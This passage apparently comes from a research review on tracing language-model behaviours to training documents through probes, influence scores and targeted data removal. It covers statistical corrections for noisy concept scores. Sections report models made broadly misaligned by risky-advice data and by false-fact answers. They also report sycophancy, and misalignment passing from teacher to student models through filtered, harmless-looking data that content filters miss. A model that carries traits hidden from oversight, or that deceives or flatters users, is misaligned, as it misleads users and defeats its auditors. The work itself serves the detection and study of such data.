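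Targeted removal rarely beat removing the same number of random documents, except for refusal, where the probe and the judge worked best. Surprisingly, removing 10 percent of the dataset didn't make the model tell users any less often that their feelings were valid, even though only about 0.2 percent of the documents contained "valid" together with a word like "feeling" or "concern".

One apparent success was a failed training run. Removing the documents that the probe ranked highest for ethical frameworks sharply reduced that behaviour, but the retrained model also scored like the mid-trained model on every other behaviour, so it had hardly become an assistant. An auditor who measured only the target behaviour would have wrongly credited the probe with the reduction.

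The experiment also only roughly reproduced real training. Of the fine-tuned model's answers, 49 percent counted as usable assistant responses, compared with 98 percent for the published OLMo 3 model.

### Catching documents and changing the model

Rosser and Lee tested their methods on a dataset with a known cause of misalignment. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model broadly misaligned, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 documents it ranked highest.

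| Method | Finance documents removed | Ordinary documents removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 (50.3%) | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 (70.8%) | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 (67.6%) | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 (76.4%) | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 (97.3%) | 163 | 0.00% |
| True labels | 6,000 (100%) | 0 | 0.00% |

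The activation method caught fewer finance documents than EK-FAC, but the retrained model gave about half as many misaligned answers. Every model was retrained on 6,000 documents, so the results are comparable. With random removal, 2,981 finance documents remained and 13.94 percent of answers were misaligned. If every remaining finance document did equal harm, the rate would be about 8.2 percent after EK-FAC, 9.1 percent after the activation method and 6.6 percent after the probe. The actual rates for the activation method and the probe were lower than these estimates, so both seem to have removed the more harmful finance documents, while EK-FAC seems to have left them in.

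Each rate comes from 800 answers, so chance variation in the answers gives it a standard error of about 1 percentage point. That is too small to explain the gap between EK-FAC and the activation method, although the rates could vary by more than that between training runs.

The control may also have been too easy. All the harmful documents were about finance, so a detector that recognised only the topic could have scored perfectly. Success on this control shows that the methods can work, but not that the probe for validating feelings measures the right thing.

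Paulo and colleagues also found that how well a method detects bad data does not always predict how much filtering with it changes the model, but EK-FAC did well in their experiments. In an equal mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, identified the bad advice with an AUROC of 0.9998. EK-FAC reached only 0.917, but filtering with it worked at least as well. When all the advice was bad, removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference to the model.

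In the target of their influence calculation, Paulo and colleagues gave misaligned and aligned answers to the same question opposite weights, which cancels features that all the answers share. This may explain why EK-FAC did better in their work than in Rosser and Lee's control.

Which examples were most influential also depended on the model. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with another model's scores, the effect was usually smaller. So even a perfect measure of each text's harmfulness would rank the documents imperfectly for some models.

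### Screening data on fixed traits

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which the harm depends on what the model already believes. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false answers about 12 well-known facts, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, and made two datasets for each fact. For the first, they told the model writing the answers to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the second, they gave it a coherent story in which the claim was true. They deleted these prompts before training, so both datasets contained only questions and harmless-looking answers.

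The instructed answers made the model more misaligned than the story-based ones for all 12 facts on one test and for 11 on another. Models that still represented the true fact more strongly after training became more misaligned. With the instructed answers, this correlation across facts was 0.96, excluding one outlier.

For seven of the facts, the researchers tested whether eight persona vectors chosen in advance could identify the worse dataset. Both false datasets scored higher than the true versions on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but about the same as each other. Only sycophancy distinguished the two false datasets for every fact, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. The researchers suspect that this reflects the instruction to assert the claim without qualification. Two content filters flagged at most 2.25 percent of any false dataset, although both flagged more than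 75 percent of openly harmful advice.

A second experiment shows a problem with comparing scores across subjects. It used wrong answers in maths, trivia, cooking and sports, at five levels of wrongness. Within each subject, dishonesty scores rose with wrongness, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. But across all 20 datasets, they correlated at only 0.05 with the misalignment that resulted from training, compared with 0.78 for machiavellianism scores. Each subject had its own baseline for dishonesty, and the sports answers scored below zero even as they became more wrong. An error that is constant within each subject doesn't change a ranking of sports answers alone, but it can badly distort a ranking of a mixed dataset.

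Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested only screening and did not remove documents and retrain. Their method also can't flag a dataset for teaching a trait that isn't on their fixed list.

### Traits that the text does not show

In some experiments, the training text seems to contain nothing for a filter to find. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output in the wrong format and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of the sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent, an effect the researchers call subliminal learning.

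Misalignment spread in the same way. A misaligned teacher model solved school maths problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions that a language-model judge rated harmless. After a student model was trained on these solutions, about 8 percent of its answers to neutral questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1 percent for students of aligned teachers.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this, and a simple version takes only a few lines. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and training on the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. For any input, let $J$ describe how the model's output changes with its weights, so that the teacher's output changes by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights move by

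$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T^{\top}\Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and almost always moves partly along it, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, and the argument fails. In the experiments, traits likewise passed reliably only between models with the same or closely matched starting points.

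A concept score describes where a document's activation lies, which may be unrelated to $\Delta_T$. Gradient-based attribution works with changes to the weights, so it could in principle do better. Cloud and colleagues failed to find the traits by reading samples, asking a language-model judge, or showing the data to a model in its prompt, but none of these methods used a probe.

It is unclear how common subliminal learning is in ordinary training. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found it in paraphrases of ordinary text despite strict content filtering, but only two of five animal preferences spread strongly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect as apparently brittle. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to the LoRA training method, which would make it less of a concern in full training runs.

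### What a failed filter means

When targeted removal does no better than random removal, the probe may have ranked the wrong documents. Or nearly every document may teach the behaviour, in which case no short list could contain the cause. The model may also have had the behaviour already, and training only brought it out. Finally, removal may have worked, but the test was too noisy to detect the effect.

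Small effects may well be noise. With 100 questions per model and a behaviour that appears in half the answers, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The 5-point drop that Paulo and colleagues measured over 12 training runs would usually go undetected in such a test. Rosser and Lee's null results are therefore good evidence against large effects but not against small ones.

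Their experiment with bold text is the best evidence that bad probes can't explain every failure of filtering. They deleted every double asterisk, the usual code for bold text, from the training data, which needs no probe because a text search finds every case. The retrained model still used bold text in as many answers as before.

They also trained the mid-trained model on coding problems alone. Every behaviour except refusal appeared, although bold text and validation of feelings were less common than after training on the full sample. If coding problems alone can produce a habit of presenting both sides, we can't expect to remove it by deleting the documents that present both sides, however accurate the probe is.

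This result could mean that the behaviour was spread across the data or that the model already had it before fine-tuning. To distinguish between these explanations, Rosser and Lee examined the mid-trained model before fine-tuning. Only 14.5 percent of its answers were usable assistant answers. When they counted only those, or started the model's reasoning with "Okay,", its behaviour was closer to the fine-tuned model's, and for some behaviours the difference disappeared. For those behaviours, fine-tuning seems mainly to have made the model act as an assistant more consistently.

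| Behaviour | Did targeted removal beat random removal? | Did training on code alone produce it? | Did the mid-trained model already show it when acting as an assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Yes | No | No |
| Validating feelings | No | Weakly | Partly |
| Bold text | No | Weakly | Partly |
| The other four | Rarely | Yes | Largely |

The results for refusal are what one would expect if particular documents teach it. Rosser and Lee confirmed this by taking the documents that the probe or the judge ranked highest for refusal and adding them to the coding data, which brought refusal back. Goodfire's success also concerned refusal, and Xiao and Aranguri had chosen requests because the model's behaviour on them changed during the stage they audited.

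Bhalla and colleagues found further signs that a filter can fail because of earlier training. They used a text search to remove questionable fan fiction from a preference dataset, but preference training still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. The earlier fine-tuning data contained many more such examples, and they suggest that other preference pairs strengthened a tendency the model already had. Their model was also quite sycophantic before preference training, and penalising sycophancy during that stage only brought sycophancy back to about its earlier level.

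This also helps reconcile Bhalla and colleagues' results on bold text with Rosser and Lee's. Bhalla and colleagues measured how much preference training increased the model's use of bold text, and some of their filters removed most of that increase. They did not try to remove the bold text that the model already used before preference training.

Existing habits may not fully explain the OLMo 3 results. Rosser and Lee repeated the fine-tuning on a version from before mid-training, which could not act as an assistant at all. After four times as much training, it showed mostly the same behaviours. Targeted removal worked somewhat better than before, especially for validating feelings, but models that showed less of a behaviour were often also worse assistants.

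In the bad-advice experiments, the behaviour was spread across the data. Every example could teach misalignment, and training on a random 5 percent of them produced at least as much of it as training on the full set. Randomly removing a fifth therefore made no difference, although the data certainly caused the behaviour. Subliminal learning is a more extreme possibility, in which even coding answers carry the trait, but it seems unlikely when the answers come from a model with a different starting point.

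Validating feelings remains the hardest case. The mid-trained model rarely continued an answer that way even when the researchers supplied the beginning, so the model seems to have learned the behavior during fine-tuning, but no method found documents whose removal made a clear difference. About 50 of the 25,000 documents contained the telltale words, and each method removed 2,500 documents at the 10 percent level. Searching the removed documents for those words would show whether they included the 50. If they did not, the ranking may be at fault. If they did, the model must have learned the behavior from documents that don't contain those words.

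## Can repeated measurement reveal and correct the noise?

An auditor needs to know how reliable the concept scores are to correct an estimate for their noise. One score per document isn't enough to measure this, because the spread of the scores mixes real differences between documents with error. If the auditor scores each document several times, differences between documents that recur count as signal, and variation among scores of the same document counts as noise.

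### What to repeat

Running the same probe on the same document twice gives the same score, so repeated measurement can reveal errors only if something changes between runs, and which errors it reveals depends on what changes.

| What changes | Errors that show up | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The labelled examples, drawn again from the same source | Sampling error in the probe direction | Spurious features that run through the whole source |
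| The prompts that generate the examples | Effects of one particular wording | Spurious features common to all the wordings |
| The document (a paraphrase, or its two halves) | Chance effects of the document's wording | Errors in the probe direction that affect both versions alike |

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) draws a similar distinction for language models that answer questionnaires. Test-retest reliability compares repeated runs of the same prompt, and parallel-forms reliability compares prompts that mean the same thing but use different words.

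An auditor who checks a probe direction only by splitting one set of examples in half can think it much more reproducible than it is. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studied directions for evaluation awareness, which is whether a model represents that someone is testing it. The study placed the same task texts in several framings of a test and several framings of ordinary use. Directions from different framings were far less aligned with each other than directions from separate halves of the tasks under one framing. The choice of framing also determined the sign of a published result about how evaluation awareness changes with scale.

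Changing only the random seed barely changes a linear probe, because a difference of means involves no randomness once the examples are fixed, and logistic regression with a penalty has a single best solution. A new seed changes a sparse autoencoder a lot, but feature 500 in one dictionary does not correspond to feature 500 in another, so the auditor has to match features before comparing them. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) found the same problem in an image classifier. The values in each dimension of its internal features had a reliability of 0.003 across seeds. Rotating the features of different runs into a common set of axes raised the reliability to 0.813.

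### Variation between and within documents

Suppose that $K$ probes, each built from its own labelled examples, score the same documents. Write the score of document $i$ from probe $s$ as

$$W_{is} = m_i + e_{is},$$

where $m_i$ is the average score the document would get from all the probes one could build in this way. The reliability of a single probe's scores is the share of their variance that comes from $m_i$.

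The intraclass correlation estimates this share from two quantities. The mean square within documents, MSW, is the variance among the $K$ scores of one document, averaged over documents. The mean square between documents, MSB, is $K$ times the variance of the documents' average scores. On average, MSW equals the error variance, while MSB equals the error variance plus $K$ times the variance of $m_i$. Solving for the two variances gives

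$$\hat\lambda_1 = \frac{\text{MSB} - \text{MSW}}{\text{MSB} + (K-1)\,\text{MSW}}.$$

With three probes, an MSB of 5.5 and an MSW of 1, the estimate is 4.5/7.5 = 0.6.

The probes need a common scale first, because small samples produce probe directions that are too long by varying amounts. The formula above also counts a constant shift in one probe's scores as noise. An auditor who only ranks documents should use the two-way version of the intraclass correlation, which excludes these shifts.

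### How many probes to average

Averaging the scores of $K$ probes divides the error variance by $K$, if the probes' errors are independent. The reliability of the average then follows the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$\lambda_K = \frac{K\lambda_1}{1+(K-1)\lambda_1}.$$

If one probe has a reliability of 0.6, three probes together reach 0.82, six reach 0.90, and 13 reach 0.95. If one probe has a reliability of 0.3, reaching 0.90 takes 21 probes.

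Li and Ni measured this kind of gain in language models. They asked 15 small models the same 2,365 science questions under 32 prompt configurations, which differed in the instructions, the order of the options and the number of solved examples. They calculated how reliably a model's results identify the questions it tends to get wrong. Averaging all 32 configurations, instead of using one, raised this reliability from 0.65 to 0.98 for the most consistent models and from 0.15 to 0.85 for Llama-3.2-1B.

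For difference-of-means probes, averaging $K$ probes from equally large samples gives exactly the same probe as combining all the examples. An auditor can therefore keep only the probe built from all the examples and use the formula to find its reliability. For example, suppose the auditor splits 1,000 examples per class into two halves and builds a probe from each. If the two probes' scores for the training documents correlate at 0.6, the probe built from all 1,000 examples per class has a reliability of 2 × 0.6/1.6 = 0.75.

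Some settings should not be averaged together, because the average can hide how results differ between them. In the same experiment, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples, and lost by 16.6 points when it contained two. The average puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Li and Ni recommend deciding before the analysis which settings are interchangeable and reporting the others separately. Two framings of "sycophancy" that lead an auditor to different documents may measure different things, and averaging them would conceal this.

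### Averaging over a data source

Auditors can also average over documents, for example to decide which of several data sources to drop. Suppose the concept has a variance of 1 across documents, of which 0.1 is due to differences between sources, and the error variance is also 1. A single document's score then has a reliability of 0.5. If the errors are independent, the average score of 1,000 documents from one source has an error variance of 0.001, so the source averages have a reliability of 0.1/0.101, or about 0.99.

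Errors from a tilted probe don't average out in this way, as the exclamation-mark example showed. If 5 percent of the error variance is common to all the documents of a source, the reliability of the source averages falls to 0.66, and adding more documents can't raise it above 0.67. Source averages are still more reliable than single scores in this example, but they would not be if 10 percent of the error variance were shared. The auditor can check for shared error by scoring the sources with several refitted probes and calculating the intraclass correlation of the source averages. This reveals the part of the shared error that changes when the probe is refitted.

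### Spearman's correction

Once the auditor has the reliabilities, correcting a correlation takes one line. As shown earlier, independent noise in a concept score and an outcome multiplies their correlation by $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_Y}$, the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Dividing by the same factor undoes the shrinkage:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\lambda_W\,\lambda_Y}}.$$

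If concept scores and influence scores correlate at 0.30 and have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, respectively, the corrected correlation is 0.30/√(0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.55. If the concept scores are averages over three probes, the auditor must use the reliability of that average, not of a single probe.

Correcting a regression slope for measurement noise requires only the reliability of the explanatory variable. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, tested this correction on synthetic data about users of a language model, with a true effect of 1. The uncorrected estimate was 0.876, with a confidence interval that ended at 0.955. Tribbia estimated the reliability at 0.861 by comparing each user's mix of tasks in different periods. Dividing the uncorrected estimate by this reliability gave 1.017, with an interval from 0.915 to 1.109.

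The correction fails if the two scores share errors. When Li and Ni computed two scores from the same training run, the scores' errors correlated at 0.28. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.7, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the corrected estimate by 0.15. Li and Ni avoided this by taking the two scores from different runs. An auditor who uses a probe for both the concept scores and the target of the influence calculation could similarly build two probes from separate examples. The probes would then not share sampling error, but they would still share any spurious feature of the source.

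### Impossible correlations

The reliabilities in the formula are estimates, and dividing by a small, uncertain number can produce large errors. With reliabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, the formula would turn the observed correlation of 0.30 into 1.34, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

Li and Ni show how often this happens with two scores that researchers use to find hard training examples. One is the size of a network's prediction error early in training, and the other is how much the probability of the right answer fluctuates during training. Li and Ni correlated the two scores across the roughly 500 training images in each class of CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. They averaged each score over two seeds and estimated each score's reliability from the same two seeds.

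Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and one was −0.06, which can happen when MSW exceeds MSB by chance. Spearman's formula gave a correlation above 1 in magnitude for 70 of the 100 classes. The largest was about 24,000. The researchers had set a minimum of one billionth for the product of the reliabilities, and without it the correlations would have had no limit.

One might hope to avoid the problem by estimating the correlation and the reliabilities from separate seeds. Li and Ni prove that this isn't enough. The square of the corrected correlation contains the factor $1/\hat\lambda$. Suppose that the chance of $\hat\lambda$ landing in any small interval just above zero is at least $c$ times the interval's width. The average of $1/\hat\lambda$ is then at least

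$$\int_0^{\delta} \frac{c}{t}\,dt = \infty,$$

so the mean squared error of the correction is infinite, even counting only the cases in which both estimated reliabilities are positive. The proof doesn't need normally distributed noise. In practice the trouble is confined to small samples and low reliabilities, because estimates near zero become exponentially rarer as the number of scored items grows.

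Their remedy starts with a significance test of each reliability. If either could plausibly be zero, they leave the correlation unchanged and report it as uncorrected. If both pass, the correction uses the upper ends of their confidence ranges instead of the estimates, which makes it cautious. With 50 items and three measurements of each, an estimated reliability below about 0.26 fails the test. An estimate just above that counts as 0.47 in the correction, so the rule multiplies a correlation by at most 2.12.

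The researchers simulated a true correlation of 0.4 between two scores with reliabilities of 0.2, which noise shrinks to about 0.08. With 500 items, the rule cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048, so the typical error fell from 0.32 to 0.22. With 50 items, the rule left the correlation uncorrected in 87 percent of the simulations and was no more accurate than making no correction. Correcting so rarely is a disadvantage when the true correlation is high. At 0.8, again with 50 items, the rule's error was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for a method that sets a minimum reliability by simulation.

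The rule raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88 on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 images together, with separate seeds for the two scores and for the reliabilities. The true value is unknown, but other estimates from the same data lay between 0.89 and 0.98.

The algebra also applies to concept scores, with documents in place of images and refitted probes in place of seeds. Impossible correlations are most likely when an auditor compares a few dozen data sources. An audit of 100,000 documents is less safe than it looks, because the significance test assumes that errors are independent between documents, while the error in a refitted probe's direction shifts every document's score. Scoring 100,000 documents with two probes therefore gives less evidence about the reliability than the test assumes, and fitting more probes would help more than adding documents. Li and Ni didn't try their rule on concept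 scores.

### Adding noise on purpose

Spearman's formula and division by the reliability are exact only for simple linear relationships. Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) can handle more complicated models. The auditor adds increasing amounts of artificial noise to the scores and refits the model each time. The auditor then extends the trend in the estimates backwards to get the estimate one would expect without any noise.

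Suppose the true slope is 1, the concept has a variance of 0.6 and the error has a variance of 0.4. If the auditor adds noise with $\zeta$ times the variance of the original error, the slope becomes

$$\hat\beta(\zeta) = \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4\,(1+\zeta)}.$$

Without added noise, the slope is 0.60. It falls to 0.43 at $\zeta = 1$ and 0.33 at $\zeta = 2$. The original error disappears at $\zeta = -1$, where the formula gives the true slope of 1. In a real application, the added noise is random, so the auditor repeats each step many times. The auditor also doesn't know the right curve. A quadratic through the three points at $\zeta = 0$, 1 and 2 gives 0.85 at $\zeta = -1$, and a straight line through the first two gives 0.77. Both improve on 0.60 but leave some of the shrinkage.

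SIMEX also requires the variance of the original error, which researchers usually estimate from repeated measurements. Standard SIMEX assumes that this error averages zero and is unrelated to the concept's true value and the outcome.

In *What Makes a Good Response?*, Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026) used SIMEX with scores from a language model to find out which kinds of answers in research interviews contribute to a study's findings. GPT-5.4 rated 16,940 answers on how much they contributed and on seven characteristics, such as clarity and relevance to the research question. The researchers regressed contribution on the seven characteristics and three measures they could compute directly. They set the amount of noise for SIMEX according to how well GPT-5.4 agreed with human raters on 100 excerpts.

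The correction raised the coefficient for relevance to the research question from 0.92 to 1.32 and lowered the one for spontaneity from 0.093 to 0.002. Changes in both directions are expected when characteristics occur together, as flattery and politeness did in the earlier example. Clarity had no significant effect before or after the correction.

Ivey and colleagues used SIMEX to check their main conclusions. It supports them, but the coefficients it produces are less certain. The study's 100 excerpts had a balanced mix of high and low ratings, and agreement tends to look better in such a sample than in ordinary data. A rating from 1 to 3, like a yes-or-no flag, also can't have purely random error. Finally, GPT-5.4 rated both the characteristics and the outcome, so some of its errors may appear in both, and SIMEX doesn't correct these shared errors.

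### Do feature weights survive a new sample?

Repeating an analysis on new documents tests its conclusions as well as its scores. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this for an audit of refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used a linear regression on 75 dictionary features to predict how likely the model was to start its answer with "I can't". They then scored the influence of each of 200 examples by estimating how one training step on that example would change the regression's weights.

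The researchers repeated the regression on three random samples of 2,000 harmful prompts. Between any two samples, 77 to 80 percent of the weights had the same sign, and the weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The lists of the most important features were less stable, with only two to four of the top five and 11 to 14 of the top 20 matching between samples. The influence scores changed even more. The gap between the average scores of examples that teach refusal and examples that teach compliance reversed direction across samples, ranging from 1.04 standard deviations one way to 0.20 the other.

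Results from two larger sets, of 3,986 and 5,326 harmful prompts, agreed much better. 96 percent of the weights had the same sign, and 40 of the 50 most influential training examples were the same. But these sets shared many prompts, which makes agreement more likely. The three smaller samples must also have overlapped, since they came from a pool of about 5,500 prompts. Results from entirely new prompts would probably agree less than these figures suggest. Habibi and colleagues treat the small-sample results as indicative only and recommend larger samples.

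One of the most stable findings across the repeated analyses was misleading. In five of the six regressions, the largest positive weight, which should mark a cause of refusal, belonged to a feature for general requests for information. Taken alone, that feature is associated with less refusal. The researchers think its positive weight offset large negative weights on other features.

### Reliable scores of the wrong thing

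Reliability is about whether scores are repeatable, not whether they measure the intended concept, which psychologists call construct validity. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) points out that a test made of copies of one question would be perfectly consistent. Refitting probes on texts from the same generator can come close to repeating one question.

Language models that simulate survey respondents show the same gap between consistency and accuracy. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models predicted 340 people's answers to two questions, repeating each prediction ten times. The intraclass correlations between runs ranged from 0.60 to 0.98. The paper notes that these figures measure consistency between runs, not agreement with the people's actual answers.

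Correcting for unreliability can make the estimate worse when a probe picks up a spurious feature. The earlier score $W = X + 0.75S + e$ mixes flattery $X$ with exclamation marks $S$, each with a variance of 1, and has a total variance of 2. If all of $e$ is sampling error from building the probe, and every set of examples has the same surplus of exclamation marks, then both $X$ and $0.75S$ stay in the score each time the probe is refitted. The estimated reliability is therefore 1.5625/2 = 0.78, even though flattery accounts for only half of the variance.

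With $\beta$ and $\gamma$ again standing for the effects of flattery and exclamation marks, dividing by the reliability changes the slope as follows:

| Effect of exclamation marks | Slope before correction | Slope after correction | True effect of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0$ | $0.50\beta$ | $0.64\beta$ | $\beta$ |
| $\gamma = 2\beta$ | $1.25\beta$ | $1.60\beta$ | $\beta$ |
| $\gamma = -2\beta$ | $-0.25\beta$ | $-0.32\beta$ | $\beta$ |

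The correction moves the estimate closer to the true effect only in the first row, where it still falls well short. In the other two rows it moves the estimate further away. Averaging a very large number of refitted probes would give the same corrected slopes, and the reliability would be close to 1, so there would be no sign of a problem.

Low reliability is more informative than high reliability. If a score's errors are unrelated to the true concept, its correlation with the concept can't exceed the square root of its reliability. With a reliability of 0.3, the correlation is at most 0.55, so an auditor can decide not to rank single documents with the probe, even without knowing what it measures. A reliability of 0.95 raises the limit to 0.97, but the actual correlation could be anywhere below that.

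Li and Ni describe a bias that no reliability correction can remove on its own. They simulated moving points with noisy position readings and asked whether each step tended to continue in the direction of the last. An error in one reading lengthens the step before it and shortens the step after it, or the reverse, which makes the points appear to turn back. Dividing by a reliability rescales this false effect along with the real one. Correlating steps from one set of readings with steps from a second, independent set, and then correcting for reliability, reduced the average error from 0.44 to 0.0007. This worked because the two sets shared no errors, whereas two probes built from the same kind of text usually share some.

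## Can a second probe serve as an instrument for the first?

An auditor who has two scores for every document can remove the shrinkage that noise causes without first estimating a score's reliability. The auditor uses the second score as an instrument, a variable that is related to the true concept but not to the first score's error or to any other cause of the outcome.

Economists use instruments when a direct comparison would be misleading. Men who served in an army differ in other ways from men who didn't, so the gap in their later earnings doesn't measure the effect of service. A draft lottery makes some men more likely to serve and is otherwise unrelated to what they earn. Suppose the men it selected were 15 percentage points more likely to serve and later earned $300 a year less on average than the men it didn't select. Dividing 300 by 0.15 gives an average loss of $2,000 a year for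 men who served because of the lottery.

*Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables* (2020) describes two requirements for an instrument. It must be related to the mismeasured variable (relevance), which researchers can confirm from the data. It must also be related to the outcome only through that variable (exclusion), which researchers often can't test and so have to argue for.

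### How the noise drops out

Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be two scores of the same concept $X$:

$$W_1 = X + e_1, \qquad W_2 = X + e_2, \qquad Y = a + \beta X + u.$$

The covariance of the second score with the outcome is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(W_2, Y) = \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Cov}(X,u) + \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(e_2,X) + \mathrm{Cov}(e_2,u).$$

If the errors are unrelated to the concept and to each other, only the first term remains. In the same way, $\mathrm{Cov}(W_2, W_1)$ reduces to $\mathrm{Var}(X)$. The ratio is therefore

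$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W_2,Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(W_2,W_1)} = \frac{\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \beta.$$

Suppose the true slope is 1, the concept has a variance of 0.6, and each score's error has a variance of 0.4. An ordinary regression on the first score divides 0.6 by that score's full variance of 1.0 and gives a slope of 0.6. The instrumental-variable estimate divides 0.6 by the covariance of the two scores, which is also 0.6, and gives the true slope of 1.

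The second score can be much noisier than the first, or on a different scale. If it were $3X + e_2$, both covariances would triple and the ratio would stay the same. The first score's scale does matter, because the slope is stated in its units.

The instrument doesn't remove the bias from errors that the two scores share. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ have a covariance of 0.2, the estimate is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the instrument corrects less than half of the shrinkage.

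### From repeated experiments to split data

Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed this approach for experiments on people and applied it to repeated surveys of Caltech students. They use a later measurement of the same behaviour as the instrument for the first. The first can also be the instrument for the later one, and averaging the two estimates makes better use of the data. In their replications of three classic experiments, allowing for measurement error changed the results substantially.

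Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, adapt the idea to scores from language models and other machine-learning methods. They randomly split the documents into two sets. For each document in the first set, they find the most similar document in the second and use its score as the instrument. Similar documents should contain similar amounts of the concept, so their scores correlate, but random errors in the two scores should be unrelated. A poor match weakens the instrument without biasing the estimate.

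The method assumes that errors are independent between documents and average zero for any given content, and that the split and the matching rule don't depend on the outcomes. Under these assumptions, it removes the noise that varies from document to document. If a model misrepresents the concept in the same way in every document, the method estimates the effect of the concept as the model represents it.

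Canen and Enamorado tested this on artificial documents with a true effect of −2. With 20,000 documents and a medium amount of noise, the root mean squared error was 0.68 for ordinary regression and 0.17 with the instrument. Adding documents reduced the error only with the instrument. With 5,000 documents and little noise, ordinary regression had the lower error, 0.18 against 0.25, because its bias was small and the instrument's estimate varied more.

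Another test put the noise into the coefficients that turn a document's features into its score, so all documents shared it. The instrument then barely helped, with a typical error of 0.92 compared with 1.01. This test is the closest to a linear probe. A probe with a tilted direction gives similar errors to documents with similar activations, so matching documents under a single probe would not remove most of its error. An auditor therefore needs two probes whose directions have separate errors.

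Canen and Enamorado also reanalysed a study of more than 544,000 speeches in Germany's 16 state parliaments. A topic model had scored how closely each speech resembled women's speeches, and speeches with higher scores drew fewer reactions, especially when men gave them. According to the paper's introduction, the correction increased the estimated effects by 50 to 100 percent for most outcomes. The detailed results are more mixed, with increases of 38 percent for the effect on applause, 33 percent for the effect on interjections, and 48 and 65 percent for the terms measuring how these effects differ between men and women.

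Some estimates also depended on how the researchers matched speeches. For reactions of any kind, the original effect was −0.066. The corrected effect was −0.067 when they matched on 200 dimensions of word use, but −0.114 when they matched on 50. The standard errors were below 0.01, so the gap is large for a choice that should affect only precision.

Their second reanalysis, of Chinese companies' spending on poverty relief, shows that the method can make an estimate less precise. The estimate rose from 0.016 to 0.021, but its standard error more than doubled, from 0.003 to 0.007, so the increase could easily be chance.

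A larger estimate is weak evidence that a correction worked. Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, replicated 67 articles and found that in most of them, estimates with instruments were significantly larger than ordinary ones. In observational studies, the gap was wider when the instrument was weaker, which suggests that some of the instruments were invalid. A stray covariance between the instrument and $u$ adds an error of $\mathrm{Cov}(e_2,u)/\mathrm{Cov}(W_2,W_1)$, which grows as the instrument gets weaker. If the stray covariance is 0.03, the error is 0.05 when the two scores have a covariance of 0.6, and 0.5 when their covariance is 0.06.

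### Which errors do two probes share?

None of these studies used concept probes, but the algebra applies to any two scores. The difficulty is finding a pair with separate errors.

| Pair of scores | Errors that can differ | Errors that the pair may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Two probes from disjoint sets of labelled examples | Sampling error in the direction | Spurious features of the source, contrast templates, the label writer's mistakes, quirks of the document's activation |
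| Probes on two layers of one model | Some noise specific to a layer | Sampling error and label mistakes if the examples are the same, and anything the later layer inherits from the earlier one |
| Probes on two models | How each model represents the text | The examples and their labels, and habits that both models learned from similar training data |
| A probe and a language-model judge that reads only the text | Errors from the activations and the probe direction | The judge's own mistakes if it labelled the probe's examples, and features of the text that mislead both |

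Splitting the labelled examples removes only sampling noise. Consider again the score $X + 0.75S + e$, which mixes flattery $X$ with exclamation marks $S$. Two such probes from disjoint examples have separate errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ but share $0.75S$. If exclamation marks have an effect $\gamma$ of their own, the estimate is

$$\frac{\beta + 0.75\gamma}{1 + 0.75^2} = \frac{\beta + 0.75\gamma}{1.5625}.$$

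Dividing by the reliability gave the same slope. This slope is correct for the probe that unlimited examples of the same kind would produce, but that probe measures the wrong thing.

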